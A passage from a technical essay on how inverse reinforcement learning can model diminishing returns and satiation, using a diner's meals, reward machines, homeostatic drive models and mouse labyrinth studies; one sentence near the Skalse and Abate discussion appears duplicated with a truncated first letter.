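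When satiation wears off over time, the state has to track its current level. In Liu and colleagues' model, the reward for eating A is b − λs, where s is the current satiation level for A. This reward is linear if the state includes the level for each food and A has two features, with weights b and λ. The first feature equals 1 when the diner eats A, and the second equals −s at that moment. With the earlier numbers (b = 3, λ = 1 and half of satiation carrying over each day), AABB and ABAB both contain four meals, worth 12 before satiation. The satiation levels at the moment of eating add up to 1 for AABB and 0.5 for ABAB, which gives the correct totals of 11 and 11.5.

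The rate at which satiation fades, however, is part of the feature rather than a weight, so the designer must know it or try several values. The satiation levels can also take many values. When half of satiation carries over each day, A's level after ten days can take 1,024 values, one for each possible sequence of meals. Rounding the level to the nearest tenth each day leaves eleven values and an error of at most 0.1. The designer can also keep only the last few steps, as SWIRL, a method for inferring animals' rewards, does with states.

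A fading memory has a practical advantage over a tally because its starting point soon stops mattering. A tally depends on when the observer starts counting. If the count begins in the diner's childhood, the next meal of A may be the thousandth and add almost nothing. If the observer arrives on day five, the tally is wrong from the start because it misses the earlier meals.

### How much memory is enough

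These constructions are all cases of the general result that any reward that depends on a finite history is linear in some set of features. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a decision process in which both the next observation and the reward may depend on everything the agent has observed and done since the episode began. If the state is that entire record, the process is an ordinary MDP, because the next record is the current one plus one action and one observation, and the reward depends only on the current record. If each possible record also has its own feature, the reward is linear in those features.

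Adding history greatly increases the number of states. For two foods and ten days, there are 2,047 possible records of meals, including the empty one. Tallies have only 66 combinations because they drop the order of the meals. But five goods, each counted from zero to ten, have 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations, and if the agent can also be in any of a hundred places, there are more than 16 million states. The reward needs only fifty weights, since the value of each good depends on its own tally, but the planner has to find a good action for every state. If goods interact, as sausages and chicken did in the experiments on satiety, the reward needs more weights too.

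Sometimes the state needs only one extra number to summarise the history. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) trains a learner to match an expert's whole distribution of total rewards when the reward is known. Optimising over all history-dependent policies is intractable, so the paper adds only the reward accumulated so far to the state. This works because the total is all that matters about the past. The diner's value depends on two totals, so the state needs both.

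Without the tally, even a neural network has to give every meal of A the same value. If a network is trained on the true value of each of the diner's ten meals, with only the dish as input, its best least-squares prediction is the average for each food, which is 1.13 for A (7.94 over seven meals) and 1.15 for B (3.46 over three). A planner that relied on these numbers would serve ten meals of B, worth 6.32 in total. A recurrent network could do better, but only because it processes the meals in sequence and builds its own memory of them.

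### What a reward without memory cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can specify with one. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

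One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. In terms of meals, a diner wants either soup at lunch and salad at dinner, or the reverse. For soup then salad to beat soup then soup, salad must earn more reward than soup at dinner. For salad then soup to beat salad then salad, soup must earn more reward than salad at dinner. No reward that depends only on the time of day and the dish can do both. If the state at dinner includes what the diner had for lunch, one feature for "different from lunch" is enough to represent this simple taste for variety.

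Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test, a linear program that either finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of these rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to contrived cases, although random sets of policies give little evidence of how often the tasks people care about would fail.

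Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that when several rewards are combined by some rule, a single Markov reward can rank all policies as the rule does only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. For example, let a policy's score be the smaller of its expected counts of A and B. Ten As or ten Bs score 0, and five of each scores 5. Under any weighted sum, the score for five of each is the average of the scores for ten As and ten Bs, so it can't beat both.

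Their second theorem concerns concave functions of total reward, such as the square root. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't convert a reward of 1 per meal into a Markov reward whose total is the square root of the number of meals. Leaving discounting aside, if the first meal adds 1, every later meal does too, so four meals are worth 4 instead of the intended 2.

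These theorems use a strict standard, under which the reward must rank every policy or trajectory correctly. Skalse and Abate accept that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. They require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the policies that training does find.

The second theorem also has an exception that helps the defender, which applies to tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. There, a new Markov reward can make the total equal any function of the old total. Any environment becomes a tree if its state records the whole history. Skalse and Abate set the exception aside because building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere. Abel and colleagues prove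 a related result, that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. The objection is weaker in the diner's case, because a weight on the third meal of B makes sense in any restaurant where the state includes the same tally.

n the diner's case the objection has less force, because a weight on the third meal of B makes sense in any restaurant, provided the state there includes the same tally.

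### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, underlies this dispute. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, 2022) gives the conditions under which it is true.

They start from preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. If these satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. The reward for an event t after a history h can then simply be the utility it adds:

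r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. Applied to 3√a + 2√b, this formula gives the diner's twenty weights. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that in general such a reward requires complete memory of the history, which a limited agent may not have.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that

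u(t·h₁) − u(t·h₂) = γ(t) (u(h₁) − u(h₂)),

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Putting the same event in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them but must never reverse it. The diner violates this. On its own, a meal of A beats a meal of B by 3 to 2. After a first meal of A, a second A brings the total to 4.24 and a B brings it to 5, so A is now behind by 0.76. The equation would need γ(t) = −0.76.

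Relabelling the meals solves the problem. If the two options are "second A", worth 1.24, and "first B", worth 2, then A is worth 0.76 less whether or not the first meal comes before it, and γ(t) = 1 works. The diner's preferences then have to cover some impossible histories, such as a second A without a first. Bowling and colleagues handle the example with two states and two actions in the same way. That example violates the fifth axiom, and later work by Abel and others resolved it by adding to the state.

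Some objectives can't be expressed as a linear reward even with features for history. Someone who scores policies by the smaller of the two expected counts is indifferent between ten As and ten Bs, but prefers to toss a coin between them, since the expected counts are then 5 and 5. This violates the independence axiom, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Adding tallies doesn't help, because the score depends on the whole distribution of possible histories, not on any single history. Tallies do work if the person cares about the smaller of the two actual counts, in which case the coin toss scores 0. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint on an expected total can also violate independence. One alternative is to replace the single reward signal with a reward that has several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional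 Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such a reward can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that this requires giving up at least one axiom.

Adding features for history lets a linear reward account for diminishing returns within a single course of behaviour, but it also makes the linear assumption much less informative. With unlimited features for history, a linear reward can reproduce any utility function over histories, so no behaviour that satisfies the four axioms could be evidence against it. The only claim still open to test is that some particular, limited piece of history matters.

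A similar problem arises if the reward can change with the date. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, show that infinitely many such rewards fit any given policy, so they add two assumptions to choose between them. One is that the reward changes as few times as possible. For a diner who usually orders A for seven days and B for the next three, the reward would then change once, after day seven. The other is that the reward combines a small number of features whose weights vary over time.

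### Learning the missing memory

If the designer doesn't know which history matters, a learning method may be able to infer it from demonstrations. Most work on this uses reward machines. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a set of nodes with rules for moving between them. Each step of behaviour produces a label, such as "room B", which together with the current node determines the next node and the reward. In a standard example, a robot must patrol four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. The current node records which room comes next, so entering room C counts as progress only after room B.

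Representing a taste for change takes three nodes: one for the start, one for "last meal was A" and one for "last meal was B". The cap of four tickets takes five nodes, and the diner's tallies take 66.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer the machine from behaviour alone, without seeing any rewards. They cite earlier work by Memarian and colleagues, in which memoryless IRL did poorly on tasks that need memory and often found no reward at all. Their own method assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert and scores each candidate machine in four steps:

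1. Run the expert's history through the machine to find its node at each decision.
2. Pair each state of the environment with a node, which gives an ordinary MDP.
3. Compute the value of every action in that MDP.
4. Calculate how probable the expert's actions would be given those values.

The score combines this probability with a prior that favours simple machines, in which most steps earn nothing and leave the node unchanged. There are too many machines to score them all, so Topper and colleagues use simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine and proposes random changes to it. It always accepts an improvement. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes accepts a worse machine, but less often as time goes on.

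They tested the method in three small grid worlds with a simulated expert, then trained a new agent on the inferred reward and measured its return under the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, avoid lava, dry off first if wet | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to an office without hitting decorations | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
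| The same, with strong coffee worth twice as much as weak | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because the expert's choices were noisy, while the learner fully optimised the inferred reward. This is good evidence that the method can recover the stages of a short task. But the true machines had only three or four nodes, and Topper and colleagues gave the method the correct number of nodes, the labels and the set of possible reward values. For the diner, that set would be 3, 1.24, 0.95 and so on, which is most of what the observer wants to learn. Even with this help, there would be more than 10⁴⁰⁰ candidate machines with 66 nodes.

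Formulas could shorten the search. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) uses machines whose transitions can compute a reward from the path so far. In principle, a single node could express the diner's square roots, though someone would still have to propose that kind of formula.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, do not need the list of reward values, only an upper limit on the number of nodes. If an agent in the same state chooses differently after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. They collect all such pairs and use a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical constraints, to find the smallest machine that keeps every pair apart. Fitting the rewards is then a separate IRL problem. They prove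 that if the observer knows the agent's action probabilities for all histories up to a certain length, the method finds a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one.

The successor paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), removes the need for labels as well, and its method learns from the raw states which distinctions matter. The paper proves that histories of length |S|u² are long enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is the maximum number of nodes. With two dishes as the states and three nodes, that is 18 meals, which allows 262,144 possible sequences. With 66 nodes, it is 8,712 meals. This is a worst-case guarantee, and shorter histories may be enough in practice. The method can also request continuations of particular trajectories to reduce the data needed. The demonstrations are again in grid worlds.

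Both methods suit tasks with distinct stages better than they suit appetite. They treat any difference in action probabilities as proof of a different node, but probabilities estimated from real choices nearly always differ a little, and the 2025 paper leaves the effect of such errors to future work. Even with perfect data, if satiation fades by half each day, every sequence of meals leaves the diner with a slightly different appetite. An exact machine would need a separate node for each appetite, whereas one number per food can store the same information.

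## Letting reward weights change with internal state

A model of appetite needs only one number per food if that number reflects the diner's current state. Neuroscientists who study thirst and hunger model value this way, and so do some designers of recommender systems. In their models, the reward weight of a drink or a song changes with how thirsty or bored the person or animal is at the time.

### Reward as relief from need

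In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs, and prove that seeking them is equivalent to keeping the body stable. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises their theory, the body's condition is a point in a "homeostatic space" with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates. The animal's drive is the distance from that point to the set point, which is the condition the body needs. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces that drive.

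Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. If its drive is the straight-line distance from having no shortage, that drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A drink that supplies one unit of water lowers the drive to 4.24 and earns a reward of 0.76, and further drinks of the same size earn less.

| Drink | Water still missing | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
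| 2 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 too much | 3.16 | −0.16 |

The fifth drink does harm because it takes the animal past its set point. Drinking also raises the value of a unit of food, from 0.53 before the first drink to 1 after the fourth. As the body later uses up water, the shortage returns and a drink regains its value. The model therefore produces satiation, with recovery over time, as well as diminishing returns.

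The falling values in the table depend on the animal also being hungry. If water were its only need, the distance would fall from 4 to 0 in steps of 1, and each of the first four drinks would be worth 1. A modeller who wants thirst alone to produce falling values has to make the drive a nonlinear function of distance. Squaring the distance, for example, makes the first four drinks worth 7, 5, 3 and 1.

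For very small amounts, drive reduction works like a linear reward with changing weights. Each good's weight is its shortage divided by the drive, so water starts at 0.8 and food at 0.6, and after four drinks the weights are 0 and 1. The weights don't measure how needy the animal is. An animal short of 8 units of water and 6 of food also has weights of 0.8 and 0.6, although it is twice as badly off. An observer could tell the two animals apart only by watching them drink. After four drinks, water's weight is 0 for the first animal and 0.55 for the second.

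Discounting matters to the equivalence between reward and stability. If D_t is the drive at time t, total discounted reward over an unlimited future is

Σ γ^t (D_t − D_{t+1}) = D_0 − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D_{t+1}.

The animal can't change its starting drive, D_0, so it collects the most reward by keeping all its later drives low. (Without discounting, the day's rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, so an animal that stayed parched until dusk and then drank would collect as much reward as one that drank at dawn.) Because every later moment counts, drinking before thirst sets in can increase the animal's total reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that animals seek nutrients before they acutely need them, and that most theories of reinforcement learning leave out the effect of internal state on a nutrient's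 value.

### Songs that recover

A streaming service can't measure a listener's satiation directly, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from how much the listener enjoys each play, which they assume the service can observe. They treat recommendation as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Their version, the rebounding bandit, is the same satiation model that gave ABAB a higher total than AABB, but with songs instead of meals.

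A greedy system always plays the song that would please the listener most at that moment. Liu and colleagues prove that this produces the optimal rotation when all songs are equally good and equally satiating and satiation isn't random. In that case, the system doesn't need to know any of the model's parameters.

With unequal items, the greedy policy can fail to maximize total reward. In one of their examples, with numbers added here, food A has a base reward of 3.875 and food B a base reward of 3, with λ = 1 and half of satiation carrying over each day. Over four days, a greedy diner eats A three times, for 3.875, 3.375 and 3.125. On day four both foods are worth 3, so the total is 13.375. The diner would do better to eat B on day three and A on day four, because B is worth 3 on either day and a day's rest raises A's reward to 3.5. The total is then 3.875 + 3.375 + 3 + 3.5 = 13.75.

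Planning ahead avoids such losses, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In a test with five items and 30 steps, computing the exact best plan took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 steps took less than two seconds and earned a similar total.

If the service doesn't know how quickly each song tires the listener, it can use Liu and colleagues' algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan. The system first plays each song many times in a row. It then estimates the satiation parameters from the decline in enjoyment, and finally plans in blocks as if the estimates were correct. The estimation step is a straight-line fit. Let x_j be the difference in reward between the first play and the j-th. Apart from noise,

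x_{j+1} = γ x_j + λγ,

so the slope of the line is γ, and the intercept divided by the slope is λ. For example, rewards of 3, 2.5 and 2.25 give differences of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The intercept is then 0.5 and the slope 0.5, so half of satiation carries over and λ = 1.

With noise, the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of plays. Liu and colleagues also bound the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses relative to a planner given the true parameters and using the same block length. Apart from a logarithmic factor, regret grows at most as the two-thirds power of the number of steps, and simulations of 60 to 400 steps came close to that rate. At that rate, a session eight times as long would lose about four times as much reward in total, or half as much per song.

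These results come from simulated listeners, and real ones might stop listening before the exploration ends. With five songs and 400 steps, the algorithm begins by playing each song about a dozen times in a row. The model also assumes that one item never makes another less appealing, though Liu and colleagues recognise that someone tired of one pizzeria would probably avoid another. The bigger obstacle for IRL is that the algorithm receives a reward after every play, while an observer who sees only what a diner orders has no rewards to fit a model to.

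### Reward maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, infer changing weights from behaviour alone. Their method, dynamic IRL, assumes that an animal has a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place. One map might reward only the water port and another only the home cage. The reward for being at place s at time t is

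r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s),

where u_k(s) is the reward on map k and α_{k,t} is the weight of that map at time t. The maps stay fixed, and only the weights change. They follow a random walk,

α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + ε,

where ε is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². This prior reflects the belief that thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with the pace of single decisions.

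The main test used data from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Two cohorts of ten mice roamed a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth branched like a tree and had 127 nodes (63 junctions and 64 dead ends). One cohort was water-restricted and could drink from a port in one of the dead ends. The other had no water restriction and no port. The water-restricted mice learned the correct series of turns to the port after finding water there only about ten times.

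With a separate reward for every node at every second, a 20-second trip would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers. Two maps and their weights require (127 + 20) × 2 = 294. Ashwood and colleagues estimate them in alternation:

1. Start with random maps and weights.
2. Compute the reward at each time step and the softmax policy that goes with it.
3. Keep the weights fixed, and adjust the maps to make the observed moves more probable, with a penalty for large values.
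4. Keep the new maps fixed, and adjust the weights in the same way, with a penalty for changes that the random walk makes unlikely.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

The number of maps, the discount factor and σ are chosen by how well the fitted model predicts held-out trajectories. In a simulated world of 25 squares, the method recovered the true maps and weights from 160 trajectories of 50 steps each.

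For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories, recorded at one-second intervals. They fitted the model to 160 of these and tested it on the other 40. Two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at home. The water port had the highest reward when a mouse entered the maze, and home overtook it after about six seconds. The other cohort, with 207 selected trajectories, also had a home map. Its second map, which Ashwood and colleagues call the "explore" map, spread reward over much of the maze, with a peak at a node near home and a very low value at home itself.

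In both cohorts, dynamic IRL predicted the held-out trajectories much better than maximum entropy IRL with a fixed reward, including a version with a neural network. This is good evidence that mice at the same node behaved differently early and late in a trip. A fixed reward for places has trouble explaining why a mouse runs to the port and then runs home, but a fixed reward could explain it if the state recorded whether the mouse had already visited the port. The comparison didn't include such a model.

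Adding the same amount to every place's reward at a given moment doesn't change the policy, so only differences between the inferred rewards at that moment are meaningful. The model can show that home overtook water, but not whether water lost value or everywhere else gained it. The model mouse also plans at each second as if its current reward will last forever, so it can't plan to let an appetite recover the way the patient diner does with food A.

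### Gradual change or sudden switches

An animal's thirst may fade gradually while its decision to go home is sudden. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that an animal has a small number of "intentions", each with its own reward, and acts on one at a time. At each step, the probability of switching to another intention depends only on the current one. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probability of each intention at each step and fitting each intention's reward to the steps that seem to belong to it.

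On the same labyrinth trajectories, this method predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL and also did better under a criterion that penalises extra parameters. When the model was fitted with two intentions, the thirsty mice were usually in the "thirsty" one early in a trip and the "tired" one later, and once tired they rarely went back to looking for water. Zhu and colleagues conclude that sudden steps may describe these changes better than a smooth curve.

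The two methods also differ in how they infer rewards, which makes the comparison less decisive. Zhu and colleagues ran both in a simulated grid where the agent switched suddenly between heading for a goal and giving up. Their method performed better, but it also did so when each method had only one intention and no switching could occur. They attribute the single-intention lead to their solver, which computes rewards from a system of linear equations instead of step by step. The solver may also explain some of their method's advantage in the labyrinth.

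The methods also treat timing differently. Dynamic IRL fits a single weight curve to all the trajectories from a cohort, whereas Zhu and colleagues' method lets each trajectory switch at its own time. If a mouse turned for home abruptly on each of ten trips, after one second on the first, two on the second, and so on, the average desire for water would fall in an almost straight line, even though the mouse never changed gradually. Zhu and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.01 to 10 to let dynamic IRL change more abruptly, which made little difference, but a larger σ still leaves every trajectory with the same curve. A fair test would compare smooth and sudden changes using the same solver and separate timing for each trip.

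Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue instead that behaviour is a mixture of "motifs" whose weights change smoothly, so that a mouse can walk and sniff at once. On recordings of freely moving mice, their model's weights predicted human labels of behaviour better than three alternatives, including a widely used method that assigns one label at a time. In the labyrinth, however, they first divided the trajectories into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, so the labyrinth results can't show whether goals change gradually. Movements may well blend into each other over fractions of a second even if a mouse chooses its destinations one at a time.

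### Switching with a short memory

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, keep the sudden switches but add dependence on location and recent history. In their method, SWIRL, an animal is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward. The probability of switching depends on the animal's location as well as its current mode, so a mouse can be more likely to switch at the water port than elsewhere. The reward within a mode can also depend on the last L states, which they combine into one enlarged state. They mostly use L = 2, meaning the current and previous positions.

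Ke and colleagues first tested SWIRL on a simulated agent that alternated between seeking water and going home. The port gave water only once per visit, so in water mode the agent earned a reward for arriving at the port or for leaving it. Using 200 runs of 500 steps each, only the version with both additions recovered the rewards accurately, though location-dependent switching alone was enough to identify when the agent changed mode. Because they built both properties into the agent, the test shows that SWIRL can detect them but isn't evidence that mice have them.

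For the thirsty mice, Ke and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, without first selecting similar ones. Both additions improved prediction on held-out trajectories. The three modes in their main model corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring. Windows of three and four states predicted even better, but gave nearly the same modes. The improvement shows that a mouse's recent path helps predict its next move. Ke and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because mice don't know the whole maze and rely on where they have just been, a reason unrelated to thirst.

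Adding history didn't improve predictions on another dataset, in which mice wandered around an empty arena with no explicit reward. The data consisted of 159 sequences of 300 "syllables", short units of behaviour such as grooming or sniffing. A reward that depended only on the current and next syllables predicted better than one that also used the previous syllable. Ke and colleagues suggest that the sequences may not depend on anything before the current syllable, but they also point to how they prepared the data. They kept only the nine most common syllables and merged consecutive repeats, so a second of grooming and a minute of grooming became the same step. If a mouse that has groomed for a minute is less inclined to continue, merging removes the evidence of it. Including the previous syllable also multiplies the number of rewards to estimate in each mode by nine, from 81 to 729, which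 can by itself make predictions worse. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether mice tire of what they are doing.

Dopamine recordings provided a partial check, independent of behaviour, on the inferred rewards. These rewards correlated with dopamine levels at 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the five modes, and at 0.04 to 0.27 in the other three.

### A sated mouse or an empty port

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling weight on water to satiation and fatigue. A simpler explanation is that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, as Ke and colleagues explain, while the trajectories Ashwood and colleagues selected were only about 20 seconds long. A mouse that drank could not get a second drink before its trajectory ended, even if it was still thirsty.

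The timing fits this explanation. The port was six moves from the centre of the maze, so a mouse that covered one node per second would arrive about when the weight on home overtook the weight on water. SWIRL's rewards fit it too. In explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, a mouse already at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse coming from elsewhere got 0.7 for arriving. Ke and colleagues read these values as a response to the 90-second rule. Neither finding rules out satiation, because a mouse that had drunk enough would also leave. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a port that kept giving water.

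The other cohort is a rough control. Those mice had no port and no shortage of water, yet their home weight also rose during each trip. Something other than drinking must therefore draw them home, perhaps fatigue or the safety of the cage, and it probably affects thirsty mice as well.

Thirst might still have declined over the night, during which each mouse made more than a hundred trips, and a mouse might have gone to the port less eagerly after hours of drinking. Dynamic IRL can't detect this because it measures time from the start of each trajectory, so it gives the 30th trip and the 130th the same weights. SWIRL doesn't track it either, because the probability of switching modes depends on the current mode and location. The model therefore treats the first drink and the fiftieth alike when the window of recent positions is the same.

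Changes in the world can also make an animal switch. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to nine thirsty mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough. The researchers found an "exploration" intention, in which mice tended to pick the spout they hadn't just tried, mainly just after the water had moved. These mice switched because the old spout had stopped giving water, not because they had tired of it.

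The cause of a change matters when someone uses the learned reward in a new situation. Suppose a researcher lengthens the corridors so that the trip to the port takes twelve seconds. Under the weights from dynamic IRL, a thirsty mouse would turn for home at six seconds, halfway to the water. Under a homeostatic model, the mouse would keep going because it would be just as thirsty. SWIRL falls between the two. If it has learned that mice tend to change mode at the port, it can apply that to the longer maze, but it would still predict that they leave a port that never ran dry. A weight that depends only on time describes when behaviour changed, so it is reliable only where the same causes occur on the same schedule.

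### A learned memory

A switching model could represent satiation by counting drinks taken, but a designer may not know what to count. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a recurrent neural network to learn what to track. They argue that a memoryless switching rule can't represent fatigue or satiation that builds up, and that a fixed window of recent steps soon has too many combinations to manage. With 127 nodes, even a two-step window has 16,129. Their model, PRISM, gives each intention a fixed reward. It processes the trajectory one step at a time, updating an internal memory and outputting a probability for each intention.

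One test of PRISM used a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. Every collision with a barrier added one to the counter, and the probability of giving up was 0.15 times the count, up to a maximum of 0.9. The counter is a good stand-in for satiation because it accumulates and then resets. PRISM's estimates followed the rising count, and it predicted held-out behaviour best, though only slightly better than the memoryless method. PRISM recovered the "abandon" reward with the smallest error, but a method with a single fixed reward had a smaller error for the "goal" reward (2.06, against 2.40 for PRISM).

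On the 238 labyrinth trajectories, PRISM had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 and SWIRL −0.73, where values closer to zero are better. If these are natural logarithms per decision, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52% and SWIRL 48%. Some of PRISM's lead may be an artefact. Its network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, and its output helps set the probability of that same action, so the model is given part of the answer unless the scoring removes that information. PRISM also uses the linear-equation solver that gave Zhu and colleagues an advantage in their grid.

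If the network tracks thirst, it does so in a memory of 128 numbers with no labels or units. A researcher can't read off from these numbers how much water a mouse must drink before it turns for home, but that amount is explicit in a homeostatic model.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Without any labels, it divided the recordings into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. Here the inferred reward changes because the operator has completed a stage of the task, not because of satiation. Yet the model represents a switch from grasping a cup to carrying it in the same way as a mouse's switch from seeking water to going home.

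## Scoring the whole course of behaviour with a non-linear function

Models with changing weights still give each meal its own reward and add the rewards up. The remaining way to explain seven meals of A and three of B is to score all ten meals together. On this view, the diner values the balance between A and B, and 3√a + 2√b scores that balance. A meal of B then has no fixed value, because its contribution depends on the other meals.

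### Concave utilities

Concave-utility reinforcement learning (CURL) builds this idea into the objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the occupancy measure d that maximises the linear value r·d. CURL maximises F(d) instead, where F is any concave function. Concave means that for any two occupancy measures d₁ and d₂, and any p between 0 and 1,

F(p d₁ + (1 − p) d₂) ≥ p F(d₁) + (1 − p) F(d₂).

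A blend of two patterns of behaviour therefore scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. For the diner, ten As score 9.49 and ten Bs score 6.32, which average 7.91, while five of each scores 11.18. With a linear function, the blend's score always equals the average, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of CURL.

Researchers developed CURL mainly for purposes other than appetite. A robot that explores a building should spread its time evenly, so its designer can maximise the entropy of its occupancy measure. A robot that imitates an expert should minimise the distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's. (Some papers write these as convex functions to minimise and speak of "convex RL" or "convex MDPs", which changes only the sign.)

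### Why a fixed reward isn't enough

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some environments and some concave objectives F, no stationary reward, meaning one that depends on the state and action but not on the time, has exactly the same set of optimal behaviours as F. Every stationary reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, whereas an objective such as entropy may have none.

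The diner's problem shows this with two states. Suppose the diner eats forever and the state is only the dish on the table, without the day number. The score is 3√a + 2√b, where a and b are now long-run averages per ten meals. The score is highest when A makes up 9/13 of the meals, or about 69%.

Two numbers describe the diner's long-run behaviour, the share x of meals that are A and the share s of days on which the diner switches from A to B. Switches from B back to A must be equally common in the long run, so s can't exceed either x or 1 − x. The possible pairs (x, s) fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0) for always ordering A, (0, 0) for always ordering B, and (½, ½) for strict alternation.

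Any stationary reward is linear in x and s, so the behaviours that maximise it form a corner, a whole edge or the whole triangle. The concave score is highest where x = 9/13, which is a line across the triangle's interior. No stationary reward can select that line alone, because every stationary reward is maximised at one or more corners. Over ten meals, the diner's score is 9.49, 6.32 and 11.18 at the three corners, and 11.40 on the line.

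### A reward that changes with behaviour

The gradient of F is the list of its marginal values, which here are 3/(2√a) for A and 1/√b for B. At seven As and three Bs, they are 0.57 and 0.58. An observer who fits fixed weights to small departures from this split will therefore correctly conclude that the diner is nearly indifferent to them. But the same weights are wrong for large departures. Under them, ten Bs score slightly higher than the diner's own plan (5.77 against 5.70), although the diner values ten Bs at 6.32 and the plan at 11.40.

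At the optimum of 6.92 and 3.08, both marginal values are 0.57. A fixed reward with these weights scores every split equally, so the optimum is only tied for best. More generally, if a concave objective F has a gradient at its optimum, that optimum is among the best options under a fixed reward that uses the gradient as its weights. If some other pattern scored higher under that reward, a small step towards it would raise F, and the original point wouldn't be the optimum. A fixed reward can therefore make the right behaviour optimal, but it can't always make it the only optimal behaviour.

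Zahavy and colleagues get around this by updating the reward as behaviour changes. They describe a game between two algorithms, one that chooses rewards and one that chooses policies. In its simplest form, the game repeats four steps:

1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies so far.
2. Set the reward equal to the gradient of F at that average.
3. Find the best policy for this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
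4. Add that policy to the list.

For the diner, suppose the list starts with a policy that tosses a fair coin every day.

| Policies so far | Average counts (A, B) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | All A |
| 2 | 7.5, 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.63 | All B |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | All A |
| 4 | 6.25, 3.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 | All A |
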